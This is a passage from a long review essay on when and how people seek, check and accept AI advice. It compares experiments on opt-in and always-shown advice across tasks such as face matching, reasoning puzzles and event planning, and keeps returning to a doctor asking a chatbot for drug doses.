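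A person and an AI can also find different things hard for no obvious reason. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2023), in *On the Perception of Difficulty*, compared the confidence of people and an AI on ten photographs. The AI had low confidence in two that people were fairly sure about. Ten photographs are too few to estimate how common this is, but they show why people can't rely only on their sense of difficulty to judge what an AI will find hard.

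The reason a case is hard probably matters more. In another of their experiments, Fügener and colleagues reduced the resolution of all 100 images, and the AI's accuracy fell from 77% to 54%. People working alone on the blurred images got 48% right. Those who could delegate got 51% right and handed over only 7.6% of the images. Blurring removes information from an image, and passing the case to an AI doesn't restore it. But an AI trained on a large part of the world's text may easily answer a question that is hard because few people have learned the answer.

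An AI can at least warn the person who asks if it is less confident when it is likely to be wrong. The image classifier could still do this on the blurred images. Declining to classify those it was least sure of would have raised its accuracy by nine points. Ada, the symptom checker in the rheumatology study, named the correct diagnosis first in 54% of cases, compared with 32% for the physicians, so asking it would often have helped them. But in difficult cases, Ada gave higher probabilities to its wrong diagnoses than to its correct ones. A physician who relied on those probabilities in a difficult case would have trusted the wrong diagnoses more.

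### Learning where the AI is weak

People can choose better when to ask an AI if they know which cases it handles badly. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether giving people this information helps. They showed 240 people the age, education, occupation and working hours of 12 Americans. Participants either judged for themselves whether each American earned over $50,000 a year or left the judgment to an AI. They delegated more often when a case felt difficult.

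Some participants could also look up how income varied with each characteristic, some how accurate the AI was for different kinds of people, and some both. Participants and the AI together got 7.2 percentage points more cases right when participants had both kinds of information than when they had neither. Either kind alone made no detectable difference. Participants with both didn't delegate significantly more cases than those with neither, so they seem to have chosen better cases to delegate. This fits the idea that, to delegate well, people need to know both what makes a case hard for them and whether it is also hard for the AI.

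Feedback on individual answers had less effect. In a further study by Fügener and colleagues, half of the 289 participants saw the AI's answer and the correct one after every image. Those who got feedback delegated 12.4% of images, compared with 12.0% in the group without it, and were no more accurate. This is weak evidence against feedback, because many participants may not have been trying hard. Both groups got only just over half of the images right, far fewer than earlier participants had on the same images. The hundred photographs were also unrelated, so they offered few patterns to learn from.

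Quiz teams had clearer patterns and learned from them. On some questions, the first player to press a buzzer could answer, and AI teammates could buzz in on their own. Teams could prevent this by muting an AI, which amounts to refusing to delegate. They muted AIs more on topics such as music and spatial reasoning, where the AIs did badly, and let them answer on literature and military history. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, and these eight achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. But 73% of their decisions to mute came later than they should have, when the AI might already have lost them points.

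The diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues suggests that people react too weakly to the AI failures they see. After watching the AI fail on one, three or five of ten diagrams, participants bid an average of 27, 24 or 21 cents for a chance to earn 50 cents with it. At those failure rates, that chance would have been worth 45, 35 or 25 cents, so its value fell by 20 cents while the bids fell by 6. However, participants had to write their own instructions for the AI and may have bid low because they doubted they could do this well.

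Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to discourage people more than failures on complex ones, because they are more surprising. They found no clear difference, and suggest that an odd pattern of errors may not bother people as long as they can see the pattern. The researchers decided where the AI would fail, so the experiment doesn't show where real AIs make mistakes. The average bids also don't show whether people learned to avoid asking the AI about the kind of diagram it had got wrong, which they would need to do when choosing when to ask.

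### When doubt leads to the right answer

A doctor's doubt is most useful when the doctor lacks a fact that the chatbot can supply. A doctor who can't remember the dose of a rarely used antibiotic will notice the gap, and because the dose is in any drug guide, a good chatbot will probably give it correctly. On most of the quiz questions that teams were unsure about, the chatbot could likewise supply the fact they lacked.

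Doubt is a less useful reason to ask the chatbot when it comes from a gap in the patient's record. If the last kidney test is six months old, the doctor is right to hesitate, but the chatbot doesn't have a newer result either. Unless it points out the missing test, it may return a precise dose that seems to resolve the doubt. The doctor needs a new blood test, and asking the chatbot could make them less likely to order one.

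People don't ask about mistakes they don't doubt, such as the outdated dose the doctor clearly remembers. Suppose a doctor would get 20 of 100 prescriptions wrong and has doubts about half of those 20. If the chatbot is right on 64% of those 10, as the image classifier was on people's mistakes, asking can correct 6.4 errors. If it is right on 95%, asking can correct 9.5. Even a perfect chatbot could correct only 10, because the doctor never asks about the other 10.

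As AI improves, the main limit on opt-in advice is therefore likely to shift from what the AI knows to how well people judge when they need help. Failing to ask matters more if people would have accepted a correction they hadn't asked for. When the quiz teams were confident in a wrong answer and the AIs offered the right one, the teams adopted it 83% of the time.

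## Do people check advice less when they asked for it?

A doctor who asks a chatbot for a dose is already unsure of it. That doubt may lead the doctor to check the reply, as supporters of letting people choose when to consult an AI expect. But the doctor may also accept the reply without checking it, because the purpose of asking was to settle the doubt.

The comparison between opt-in and always-shown advice depends partly on whether asking makes people less careful or more careful. The worked example assumed that a doctor accepts 90% of the chatbot's wrong answers on hard cases, whether or not they asked for them. If the doctor accepted only 70% of the wrong answers that appeared unasked, always-shown advice would lead to 4.9 errors per 100 prescriptions instead of 5.7, while opt-in advice would still lead to 8.4. If asking made the doctor more careful, the gap would narrow.

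### Advice that people request or pay for

Researchers have mostly studied requests for advice separately from reactions to it. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covered 143 articles, in which the research on who asks for advice came largely from companies and the research on how people use it came largely from laboratories.

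Studies suggest that people are more willing to act on advice they asked for than on advice they didn't. *The contextual effects of advice solicitation on advice outcomes* combined a survey about recent advice with a study of imagined situations. People rated unrequested advice as less useful and were less likely to follow it, though this also depended on how open they were to advice at the time. Cambridge Judge Business School describes a study of nearly 900 workers, who trusted advice far more when they had asked for it. When colleagues volunteered advice, the workers suspected them of acting out of self-interest, even if they were friends.

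A doctor may not suspect the hospital's software of selfish motives, so the difference could be smaller for AI. People might also trust advice more without checking it less. But if doctors are more willing to act on dosing advice they asked for, they will also be more willing to act on it when it is wrong.

Paying for advice has a similar effect in experiments. In *Do we listen to advice just because we paid for it?* (Gino, 2008), 73 students estimated the dates of events in US history, then answered the same questions again with the option of seeing another student's estimates. This advice was free for one set of 15 questions and cost $4 for another. Of the students, 95% took the free advice and 56% bought the paid advice. In a second experiment, 88 people were given both free and paid advice, with no choice. The table shows how much weight they gave the advice.

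| | Free advice | Paid advice |
|---|---|---|
| People chose whether to get it | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Everyone got it | 0.42 | 0.62 |

The advice came from people who knew about as much as the participants, so the sensible weight was about 0.5. People gave free advice roughly that weight, but they gave paid advice too much. According to the British Psychological Society, a third experiment found that people gave advice even more weight when it cost more. Gino attributes this to the sunk cost fallacy, in which people use something just because they have already paid for it.

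The students who bought advice had been about as confident in their first answers as those who didn't, and the same buyers gave free advice a weight of only about 0.4. Both results count against another explanation, that only unsure people buy advice, although Gino cites Gibbons, Sniezek and Dalal (2003) as evidence that people who are unsure of a decision are more likely to seek advice. Being able to choose seems to have mattered less than paying, since the two rows differ by 0.04 for free advice and 0.10 for paid. The rows come from separate experiments, though, and the students chose once for each set of 15 questions, while a chatbot user chooses case by case.

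Other researchers need to confirm these results, given the doubts about the data in Gino's 2006 paper on task difficulty. Gino wrote the 2008 paper alone, and *Living #136*, the Many Co-Authors page for recording where its data came from, has no statement from her. Sniezek and colleagues (2004) and Patt and colleagues (2006) also found that people used advice more when they had committed money to it. Both studies used expert advice, so people may have taken the price as a sign of quality.

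A doctor who asks a chatbot gives up half a minute rather than $4. If people also want to justify small efforts, the doctor might be slightly more willing to use the reply. These experiments didn't test that, because they varied the price of the advice rather than the effort of asking for it.

### Puzzles with a chatbot that was sometimes wrong

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied what people do with answers they requested from a chatbot. Across three experiments, 1,372 people made 9,593 attempts at short reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

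Most participants had a chat window next to each puzzle, where they could ask OpenAI's GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. Participants could ignore the chatbot or reject its answer.

In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory. About a third had no chatbot, and the others consulted one on just over half of the puzzles.

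| | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Having the chatbot raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 14 points when it was wrong. These averages include puzzles on which people could have asked the chatbot but didn't. When they did ask, they gave the chatbot's answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong.

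Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But they inferred the lack of scrutiny from people's answers and didn't observe whether anyone checked. The chatbot also gave the intuitive but wrong answer to the puzzle. Some participants had probably reached that answer already and asked the chatbot to confirm it. Others may have worked through the puzzle and made the same mistake.

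When the chatbot was wrong, people asked it on 53% of puzzles and gave its answer on 80% of those, so they accepted its error on 42% of puzzles. Their accuracy fell by only 14 points, so for every three wrong answers they accepted, they lost about one right answer that they would have given without the chatbot.

People with the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77 out of 100 on average compared with 65 for those without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Those who happened to get more puzzles that the chatbot answered wrongly were not detectably less confident. This matters because people who feel sure have little reason to check the advice.

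### Time pressure, rewards and feedback

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, time pressure did not lead people to ask the chatbot more often, or to follow its wrong answers more often when they asked. The 485 participants could use the chatbot on all but one puzzle, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit cut accuracy on the puzzle without the chatbot from 47% to 33%. People with the time limit asked the chatbot 50% of the time, compared with 54% for people without the limit. When they asked, they followed wrong answers 72% of the time, compared with 75%.

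The countdown did make it harder to find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. When people under time pressure asked the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they rejected that answer and solved the puzzle themselves only 6% of the time, compared with about 18% for people in ordinary conditions. A rushed doctor may likewise notice that a dose looks odd but not have time to work out the right one.

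The chatbot helped rushed people a lot when it was right. Under the countdown, people who used it at least twice solved 71% of the puzzles on which it was right, compared with 47% for people who had neither a chatbot nor a countdown. A hospital that took the chatbot away from its busiest doctors would lose this benefit too.

The third experiment, run online with 450 people, tested whether people check more when they have a reason to. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The others got no rewards or feedback.

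| | Ordinary conditions | Rewards and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the chatbot's wrong answer after asking | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Followed the chatbot's right answer after asking | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Solved the puzzle without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Solved the puzzle when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Solved the puzzle when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |

With rewards and feedback, people rejected twice as many wrong answers and followed slightly more of the right ones. They became better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. This is good evidence that people who ask for advice can check it more than they usually do.

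Even so, they accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Wrong answers from the chatbot also lowered their accuracy by 19 points, compared with 12 for the others, because they had more right answers to lose. The experiment can't show whether the rewards or the feedback caused the improvement. If it was mainly the feedback, the improvement would be hard to reproduce in a clinic, where doctors rarely get feedback so quickly.

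### Who resisted the wrong answers

Across all the experiments, when people asked the chatbot and it was wrong, they gave its answer 73.2% of the time. They rejected its answer and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time.

Shaw and Nave compared people who gave the wrong answer with those who rejected it and solved the puzzle. People whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher had 4.4 times the odds of giving the wrong answer. The odds were 63% lower for people who scored one standard deviation higher on a two-minute reasoning test, and 54% lower for people who scored one standard deviation higher on enjoyment of hard thinking.

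Trust also affected who asked. In the second experiment, people who used the chatbot at least twice trusted AI more than those who used it once or never, and were therefore more inclined to believe the chatbot. They enjoyed hard thinking slightly less but did equally well on the reasoning test.

Participants in these experiments received only answers they had asked for, so the results can't show whether asking made people less critical. The online participants were also told not to use outside help, so they had only their own reasoning to check the chatbot. A doctor could check an answer much better by looking it up in a drug guide.

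### Plans with a missing step

Chatbots often write longer texts, where the mistake may be an omission. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) tested whether people notice such omissions. In the first experiment, 200 US adults planned four events: a staff retreat, a recruitment open house, a camping trip and a dinner party. They could press a button to see advice that GPT-4 had written earlier.

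The researchers had secretly deleted one important step from each piece of advice. The camping advice didn't mention how to get to the campsite, and the dinner party advice left out inviting the guests. An on-screen note warned participants that such systems can make mistakes and suggested checking important information. The most complete plan for each event would win $10.

Participants asked for advice on 81% of their plans. Of the 200 participants, 126 asked every time and 16 never asked. Participants asked more often when they were less confident in their own planning and more confident in the AI. Among those who asked, those less confident in themselves also stuck more closely to the AI's text.

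In the second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned about half of the 300 participants to see the advice for the second and third events. The rest planned all four events alone. The researchers deleted two further steps from each piece of advice. They used ChatGPT to score the plans in both experiments.

| | Requested advice | Declined advice | Assigned advice | Assigned no advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
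| Included the deleted steps | 15.2% | 30.5% | 17.9% | 24.7% |
| Covered the steps in a model plan | 55.0% | 27.4% | 55.5% | 43.5% |
| Plans more than 80% similar to the AI's text | 53% | 5% | 25% | 1% |

The first two columns come from the first experiment and the last two from the second. In both, people with advice wrote fuller plans but were less likely to include the steps deleted from the AI's advice. The advice seems to have drawn their attention to the steps it listed and away from the others. Most people without advice missed the deleted steps too, so even careful participants could easily have overlooked them.

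The second experiment is better evidence that the advice itself caused the difference in how often people included the deleted steps, because they didn't choose whether to get advice. The difference was about 7 percentage points, compared with 15 in the first experiment, where the people who asked for advice may have been worse planners to begin with.

The last row of the table seems to show that people copy more advice when they have asked for it. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people who seek advice voluntarily are more likely to hand the whole task over to the AI. But the two experiments differed in other ways. The advice always came as bullet points in the second experiment, while some people in the first saw it as ordinary paragraphs. Everyone in the second experiment had also planned an event alone before seeing any advice, which may have given them a pattern to follow.

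The plans written without advice also differed between the experiments, covering 27% of the model plan's steps in the first and 44% in the second. Either the people who declined advice put less into their plans, or the experiments differed in ways unrelated to asking. The gap between 53% and 25% is therefore only weak evidence that asking makes people copy more.

### Two explanations

People might accept more of the advice they ask for because those who ask were already more likely to accept it, and asking itself has no effect. For example, a doctor who is unsure or who trusts AI is more likely to ask a chatbot for a dose, and would also be more likely to accept the chatbot's dose if it appeared without being requested.

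Much of the evidence fits this. The event planners who doubted themselves asked more and copied more, and the puzzle solvers who trusted AI asked more and accepted more wrong answers. In the second planning experiment, less confident people included fewer of the deleted steps, and having advice made no detectable difference to this pattern. Colombatto and colleagues also cite a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues, in which workers who were more confident in a task reported putting more effort into thinking critically about the AI's output.

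The other explanation is that asking itself makes people less critical of the advice. Once the doctor has decided to let the chatbot work out the dose, they may stop working it out themselves. They may also want to feel that asking was worthwhile, as people seem to when they have paid for advice.

A doctor may also ask for advice too early, before thinking about the dose. Kämmer and colleagues report that people who hadn't first made their own estimate gave final estimates closer to the advisor's. Advice that is always shown can cause the same problem if it appears as soon as the doctor opens the patient's record.

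A rough calculation suggests that differences in who asks can't fully explain the gap in copying between the two planning experiments. Suppose people in the second experiment would also have asked for 81% of plans if they could, and would have copied 53% of those. Even if they had copied none of the rest, 43% of all plans would have been near-copies, but only 25% were. Differences in who asks therefore explain at most about 10 points of the 28-point gap, and the rest comes from asking itself or from other differences between the experiments.

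There is also evidence that asking makes people more careful. In the experiment by Nair and colleagues that Liu cites, misleading advice swayed people less when they had asked for it. Such an effect could go unnoticed in ordinary use because the people who ask are also the most inclined to accept the answer.

Hospitals would need different remedies depending on which explanation is right. If doctors accept wrong doses because they are unsure, they need an easier way to check, such as a link from the chatbot's answer to the right page of the drug guide. Showing the advice to everyone won't make those doctors more critical. If the act of asking makes doctors less critical, the software could ask them what dose they would prescribe before it shows the chatbot's answer.

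### An experiment to tell them apart

Researchers have compared people who choose when to ask for advice with people who always see it, using face matching and film questions. These comparisons alone can't show whether asking makes people check advice less, because the people who choose see advice only on the cases they ask about, while the others see it on every case. To separate the effect of asking from the effect of the cases, researchers would need to grant or refuse requests at random.

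Everyone would first answer each question alone and rate their confidence. One group would then have a button for requesting the AI's answer. The computer would show that answer on a random half of the questions where they pressed the button and a random half of those where they didn't. A second group would have no button and would see the AI's answer on a random half of all questions. Some of the AI's answers would be wrong.

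Researchers could use the refused requests to measure how well people do alone on the questions they want help with. They could then tell how many of the AI errors people accepted replaced a right answer and how many replaced a wrong one.

Comparing the two groups would show whether asking matters. Suppose people in the first group press the button on 60% of questions, and they accept wrong answers 80% of the time when they asked and 40% of the time when they didn't. Overall, they accept 64% of the wrong answers they see. The second group contains the same mix of sure and unsure people, so it should also accept about 64% if asking makes no difference. If the second group accepts only 50%, asking has made the first group less critical. If the second group accepts 75%, asking has made the first group more careful.

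People may resist advice they have just declined. Kämmer and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Van Swol and colleagues in which people with more power made less use of advice only when they had turned it down and received it anyway. Such resistance would lower the first group's 40% and could hide an effect of asking. Researchers could avoid this by comparing the groups only on questions where people had very little confidence in their first answer. Nearly everyone with a button would ask for advice on those questions, so hardly anyone would have declined it.

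### How people say they check

Outside experiments, people can look things up, and many say they do. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults by researchers from Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. The survey included an open question about whether, why and how people check what AI tools produce. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do. Another 24% said they rarely or never check.

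A quarter said they compared the AI's output with other sources, such as a search engine or the websites it cited. Others said they check when a topic is important, or when a mistake would embarrass them at work. People who didn't check said that they trusted the AI, that they used it only for unimportant things, or that checking took too long. One wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

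These figures probably overstate how much people check. People may not want to admit that they don't check, and "at least sometimes" could mean once in twenty answers. The event planners had an on-screen reminder to check and a chance to win a prize, yet they often copied the AI's text almost word for word. However, the survey covers everyday situations in which people choose what is worth checking, while the experiments gave them puzzles to solve and imaginary parties to plan.

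The reminder may also have been too vague. In another part of the survey, people marked the wording they found helpful in sample notices about AI. They preferred reminders to check the results over statements that AI makes mistakes, and some wanted to know exactly how to check. People don't necessarily act on notices they find helpful, but a doctor could act more easily on "compare this dose with the drug guide" than on "AI can make mistakes".

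What prompts people to check an answer may matter more than how often they check. In the survey, 11% said they check when an answer looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know. Kelley and colleagues warn that people who wait for such signs may miss errors that are hard to spot. This is a particular problem for people who ask because they don't know the answer. A doctor would do better to look up every dose of an unfamiliar drug, even when the chatbot's answer seems reasonable.

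## Does opt-in advice lead to fewer errors than advice shown every time?

A hospital choosing between a chatbot that doctors can consult and an AI that suggests a dose for every patient mainly needs to know which leads to fewer wrong prescriptions. Experimenters can test this by having people work with the same AI under both arrangements and counting all their mistakes, including those they made without consulting it.

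Only a few experiments compare opt-in advice with advice shown every time, and their participants were members of the public working online. When the AI was usually right, neither arrangement led to detectably fewer mistakes. When the AI was nearly always wrong, choosing when to ask helped slightly at best, because people asked almost every time.

### Swapping ingredients in meals

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals. For each meal, people had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate with one that contained little but tasted similar. They chose both ingredients from lists of about ten. A simulated AI suggested swaps and explained them. It found the right ingredient to remove in 75% of meals. In the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested removing one that contained little carbohydrate.

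Each person worked under two of several arrangements. In some, the AI's suggestion appeared straight away. In three others, meant to make people think first, people had to click a button to see the suggestion, give their own answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. Another arrangement had no AI. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Three designs meant to make people think |
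|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Agreed with the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

The three designs cut agreement with wrong suggestions by a quarter, but people still did much better on the meals with wrong suggestions when they had no AI.

Across all meals, the designs made no detectable difference to accuracy, so they must have led to fewer right answers on the meals where the AI was right. The averages imply that people got about 72% of those meals right if they saw the suggestion at once and 67% with the designs. This five-point loss applied to three quarters of the meals, and the 19-point gain applied to the quarter where the AI was wrong, so the two nearly cancelled out. If people had reacted the same way to a more accurate AI, showing the suggestion at once would have produced more right answers overall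 once the AI was right more than about 80% of the time.

These results are weak evidence about the button on its own. Buçinca and colleagues pooled it with the other two designs and report only that the three did not differ significantly. With so few people using each design, they could have missed a sizeable difference. They also don't report how often people clicked the button. Depending on how often they did, people with the button could have worked mostly without AI or seen almost as much wrong advice as people who had no choice.

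A hospital might also find the safer designs unpopular. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

### Matching faces

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) compared opt-in advice with advice shown every time. In the first experiment, 80 people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. For half of the 160 pairs, the AI's answer was on the screen from the start, and for the other half, people could press a key to see it. The AI was a real face recognition model that was right on 92.5% of the pairs. People knew that it could be wrong, but not how often.

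When people could choose, they asked for the AI's answer on 26.5% of pairs. Their overall accuracy was not detectably different from when they always saw the answer. On pairs the AI got right, their odds of answering correctly were 13% lower with opt-in advice, a difference that was only just statistically significant. On pairs the AI got wrong, their odds were about 40% higher with opt-in advice, but this could be due to chance, since each person saw only six such pairs under each arrangement.

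When people with opt-in advice didn't ask for it and the AI was wrong, their odds of being right were about twice as high as when its answer always appeared. But their odds were 28% lower when the AI was right, because they missed its corrections.

People agreed with the AI more often when they had asked for its answer than when it appeared unasked. Kokje and colleagues conclude that this was true whether the AI was right or wrong, but their analysis shows that the difference came mainly from pairs the AI got right. When the AI was wrong, people were least accurate if they had asked for its answer, but not significantly less accurate than if it had appeared unasked. That comparison includes only about 130 requested wrong answers, assuming people asked about these pairs as often as the rest. The result is therefore weak evidence that people are more easily misled by advice they ask for.

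The experiment is better evidence that people can choose sensibly when to ask. In a later experiment by the same team, people got about 88% of pairs right before seeing any advice and about 92% right when the AI's answer always appeared, a gain of about four percentage points. Asking about a random quarter of the pairs would have raised accuracy by only about one point. But if accuracy was similar in the first experiment, people who chose when to ask scored only about half a point lower than they would have with constant advice, so they seem to have asked mostly about pairs on which they needed the AI. This calculation is approximate because it compares different groups of people.

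A doctor who chose this well could save time by reading about a quarter as many suggestions, while making nearly the same number of mistakes.

### Film questions with an AI that was nearly always wrong

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested the effect of advice from an AI that is almost useless. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film. Few people write about such details online, so a language model that has learned mostly from text is likely to invent an answer. The advice consisted of recorded replies from one such model, Step 3.5 Flash.

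In one study of 843 people, those who had the AI could choose whether to see its reply to each question. In another, of 853 people, the reply appeared automatically. Both also included groups without AI. People could always answer "I don't know". Some earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know".

| | No AI | Optional advice | No AI | Automatic advice |
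|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know", no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 35% | 1% |
| Right, no money at stake | 28% | 11% | 27% | 7% |
| "I don't know", money at stake | 41% | 8% | 39% | 7% |
| Right, money at stake | 27% | 16% | 27% | 14% |

With AI advice, people nearly stopped admitting that they didn't know an answer, whether the advice was optional or automatic. With no money at stake, they answered 88% of the questions wrong when advice was optional and 92% when it was automatic, compared with about 40% without AI. The two advice groups were in separate studies, and Marcoccia and colleagues don't test the difference between them. The comparison is still reasonable because the studies used the same questions and recorded replies, and the groups without AI scored almost the same.

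With no money at stake, people who could choose asked for advice on an average of 5.27 of the six questions, or 88%, so they saw almost as many wrong replies as people who were shown advice every time. This happened even though the conditions strongly favored opt-in advice, since people who didn't ask avoided a lot of bad advice and missed almost no good advice.

With money at stake, people asked for advice on an average of 4.53 questions, or 76%. They also gave more right answers, but only if they had the AI. (One sentence about the automatic-advice study has this reversed, but its figures show the same pattern.) Even with the payments, people with the AI did much worse than they would have alone. Under the payment rule, the average person would have lost about 36 cents with optional advice and 39 cents with automatic advice, compared with 3 or 4 cents without AI.

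With no money at stake, people with the AI did about as well as someone who copied its answers. Under the researchers' answer key, one of the 18 recorded replies is correct (that the turtle was green), and another might be (that a football kit was white with blue trim, when the right answer was white and red). Copying a random reply to every question would therefore have given between 6% and 11% right answers, and people scored 7% or 11%.

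In another of the studies, people also rated their confidence out of 100. With no money at stake, those who could ask the AI were right far less often than those without it, yet their confidence averaged 76, compared with 30 for the others.

The researchers picked questions that this model would get wrong, so the study doesn't measure how often chatbots mislead people. When they asked three leading models the same questions in 2026, all three failed on one question but were often right on the others.

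### The comparisons side by side

The table compares opt-in advice with advice that appeared every time. For the meals, the "opt-in" results also include the other two designs.

| Task | AI accuracy | How often people asked | Effect of opt-in advice when the AI was wrong | Effect overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping ingredients | 75% | Not reported | Less agreement with wrong advice (48%, not 64%) | None detected |
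| Matching faces | 92.5% | 26.5% of pairs | Perhaps more right answers, but could be chance | None detected |
| Film questions, no money at stake | Almost always wrong | 88% of questions | Slightly more right answers (11%, not 7%) | The same, as the AI was nearly always wrong |

People asked for advice far more often about films than about faces, which makes sense because they could judge most faces correctly on their own but knew only about a quarter of the film answers. So opt-in advice gives people little protection from an AI's errors on tasks where they find nearly every question hard. A doctor on a familiar ward might ask about one patient in ten. The same doctor, covering for a colleague in another specialty, might ask about nearly all of them, and would then see about as many wrong doses as if the software displayed a dose for every patient.

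The lack of a detectable difference doesn't prove that opt-in advice and advice shown every time are equally safe. In the task with faces, the data were compatible with opt-in advice lowering the odds of a right answer by as much as 18% or raising them by as much as 5%. If people who always see the advice get about 92% right, opt-in advice would change their accuracy by somewhere between a drop of about 1.5 percentage points and a gain of 0.4 points. In a hospital where staff write 10,000 prescriptions a month, a drop of 1.5 points would mean 150 more wrong prescriptions each month.

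Similar error totals can also consist of different mistakes, since opt-in advice leaves more of people's own errors in place while constant advice adds more of the AI's. Kokje and colleagues suggest holding advice back in high-risk settings such as passport control or healthcare, where scepticism matters more than speed. They also warn that when an AI is much more accurate than people, rejecting or missing its right answers becomes the bigger problem. These recommendations conflict at passport control, where the stakes are high and the software may be far better than the officer. There, the software's accuracy seems the better guide, unless one kind of mistake is much more harmful than the other.

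The main evidence for opt-in advice is still the mammography study in which readers did better when they clicked to reveal marks than when they were shown them all. However, the marks revealed by clicking also came with more information.

### Who presses the button

Average results for opt-in advice combine people who ask often with people who hardly ask at all. This difference may depend partly on how much people enjoy hard thinking, which psychologists call need for cognition. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), 142 people chose the better of two sets of exercises for fictional characters, such as a cook who wanted to become more flexible. Depending on the question, they got no help, the AI's reasons alone, its reasons and recommendation, or a button that revealed both.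 People who enjoyed hard thinking less were unlikely to press the button.

For these people, opt-in advice may be the same as having no AI. The pooled results of the 2021 meal experiment can't show whether this happened, because two of the three designs gave people the AI's suggestion whether or not they asked for it.

In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, by contrast, heavier users of the chatbot enjoyed hard thinking slightly less. The tasks may explain the conflict, since asking the AI can save effort on a puzzle but adds reading when someone could just pick one of two sets of exercises. A chatbot that gives doctors only a drug dose might therefore appeal to those who least want to think the decision through, while one that gives a page of reasoning might put them off.

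Buçinca and colleagues also used the exercise data to train software that chose what help to give, including whether to offer the button. In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 people, those who used software trained for accuracy made significantly better decisions than those who got any other kind of support. But the researchers had told the software whether each recommendation was right, which a real system wouldn't know. The result suggests that a button could be useful for some people and cases but not the best choice for all of them.

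### Asking for an answer and asking for a check

An opt-in system can show the AI's answer every time and make only the check on that answer optional. For example, a hospital could show a suggested dose for every patient and let the doctor ask for information to help check it, such as how close the decision was or what a colleague would prescribe.

Kokje and colleagues ran a similar second experiment with 77 people. The AI's verdict on each pair of faces was always visible. For some pairs, people also saw a score for how similar the faces were, while for others they had to press a key to see it. They asked for the score on 12.6% of pairs. When they did, they agreed with the AI less often than when the score appeared automatically, which is the opposite of what happened when people asked for the AI's answer.

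Kokje and colleagues explain this by saying that people who ask for an answer doubt their own judgement and so tend to accept what they get, whereas people who ask for a score already have the AI's answer and doubt it. If so, asking does not by itself make people less critical, and the greater agreement in the first experiment may come from the uncertainty that led people to ask.

They asked for the score on 20% of the AI's wrong answers and 12% of its right ones, so their doubts about it were partly justified. But the AI was wrong so rarely that about 88% of the scores they requested were for right answers. On pairs the AI got right, the odds of a correct final answer were 30% lower when people had asked for the score than when it appeared automatically. Asking made no detectable difference on pairs the AI got wrong.

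The score was also a poor check because it came from the same calculation as the answer. The software reported a match whenever the score was above 60%, so the score could show that a decision was close but could never contradict it. A doctor who asks a chatbot how sure it is may face a similar problem if the chatbot's reply is based on the same mistake as its first answer.

### Second opinions on request

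Another person's opinion can contradict the AI. In *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), people decided whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. Everyone saw an AI's answer for each review, and 15 of the 20 answers were right. Second opinions came from other online workers who had judged the same reviews without seeing the AI's answers.

In the first experiment, with 428 people, some participants saw a second opinion on every review. When it came from workers who usually agreed with the AI, participants accepted about 12 percentage points fewer of the AI's wrong answers but rejected about 6 points more of its right ones. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the effects largely offset each other, and accuracy did not change detectably. Participants also took longer. In another experiment, telling people that the second opinion came from another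 AI instead of a person made little difference.

Lu and colleagues then ran an experiment with 336 people in which the second opinion appeared only on request. The researchers hoped people would ask mainly when the AI was wrong. One group could request opinions from workers who had agreed with the AI on 77% of the reviews, and another from workers who had agreed with it on only 30%. A control group saw only the AI's answers.

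Most people never asked for an opinion; 34% of the first of these groups and 39% of the second requested at least one. The table shows how often those people asked.

| Second opinions came from workers who | Asked when the AI was right | Asked when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Usually agreed with the AI | 46.5% | 50.6% |
| Usually disagreed with the AI | 37.5% | 43.1% |

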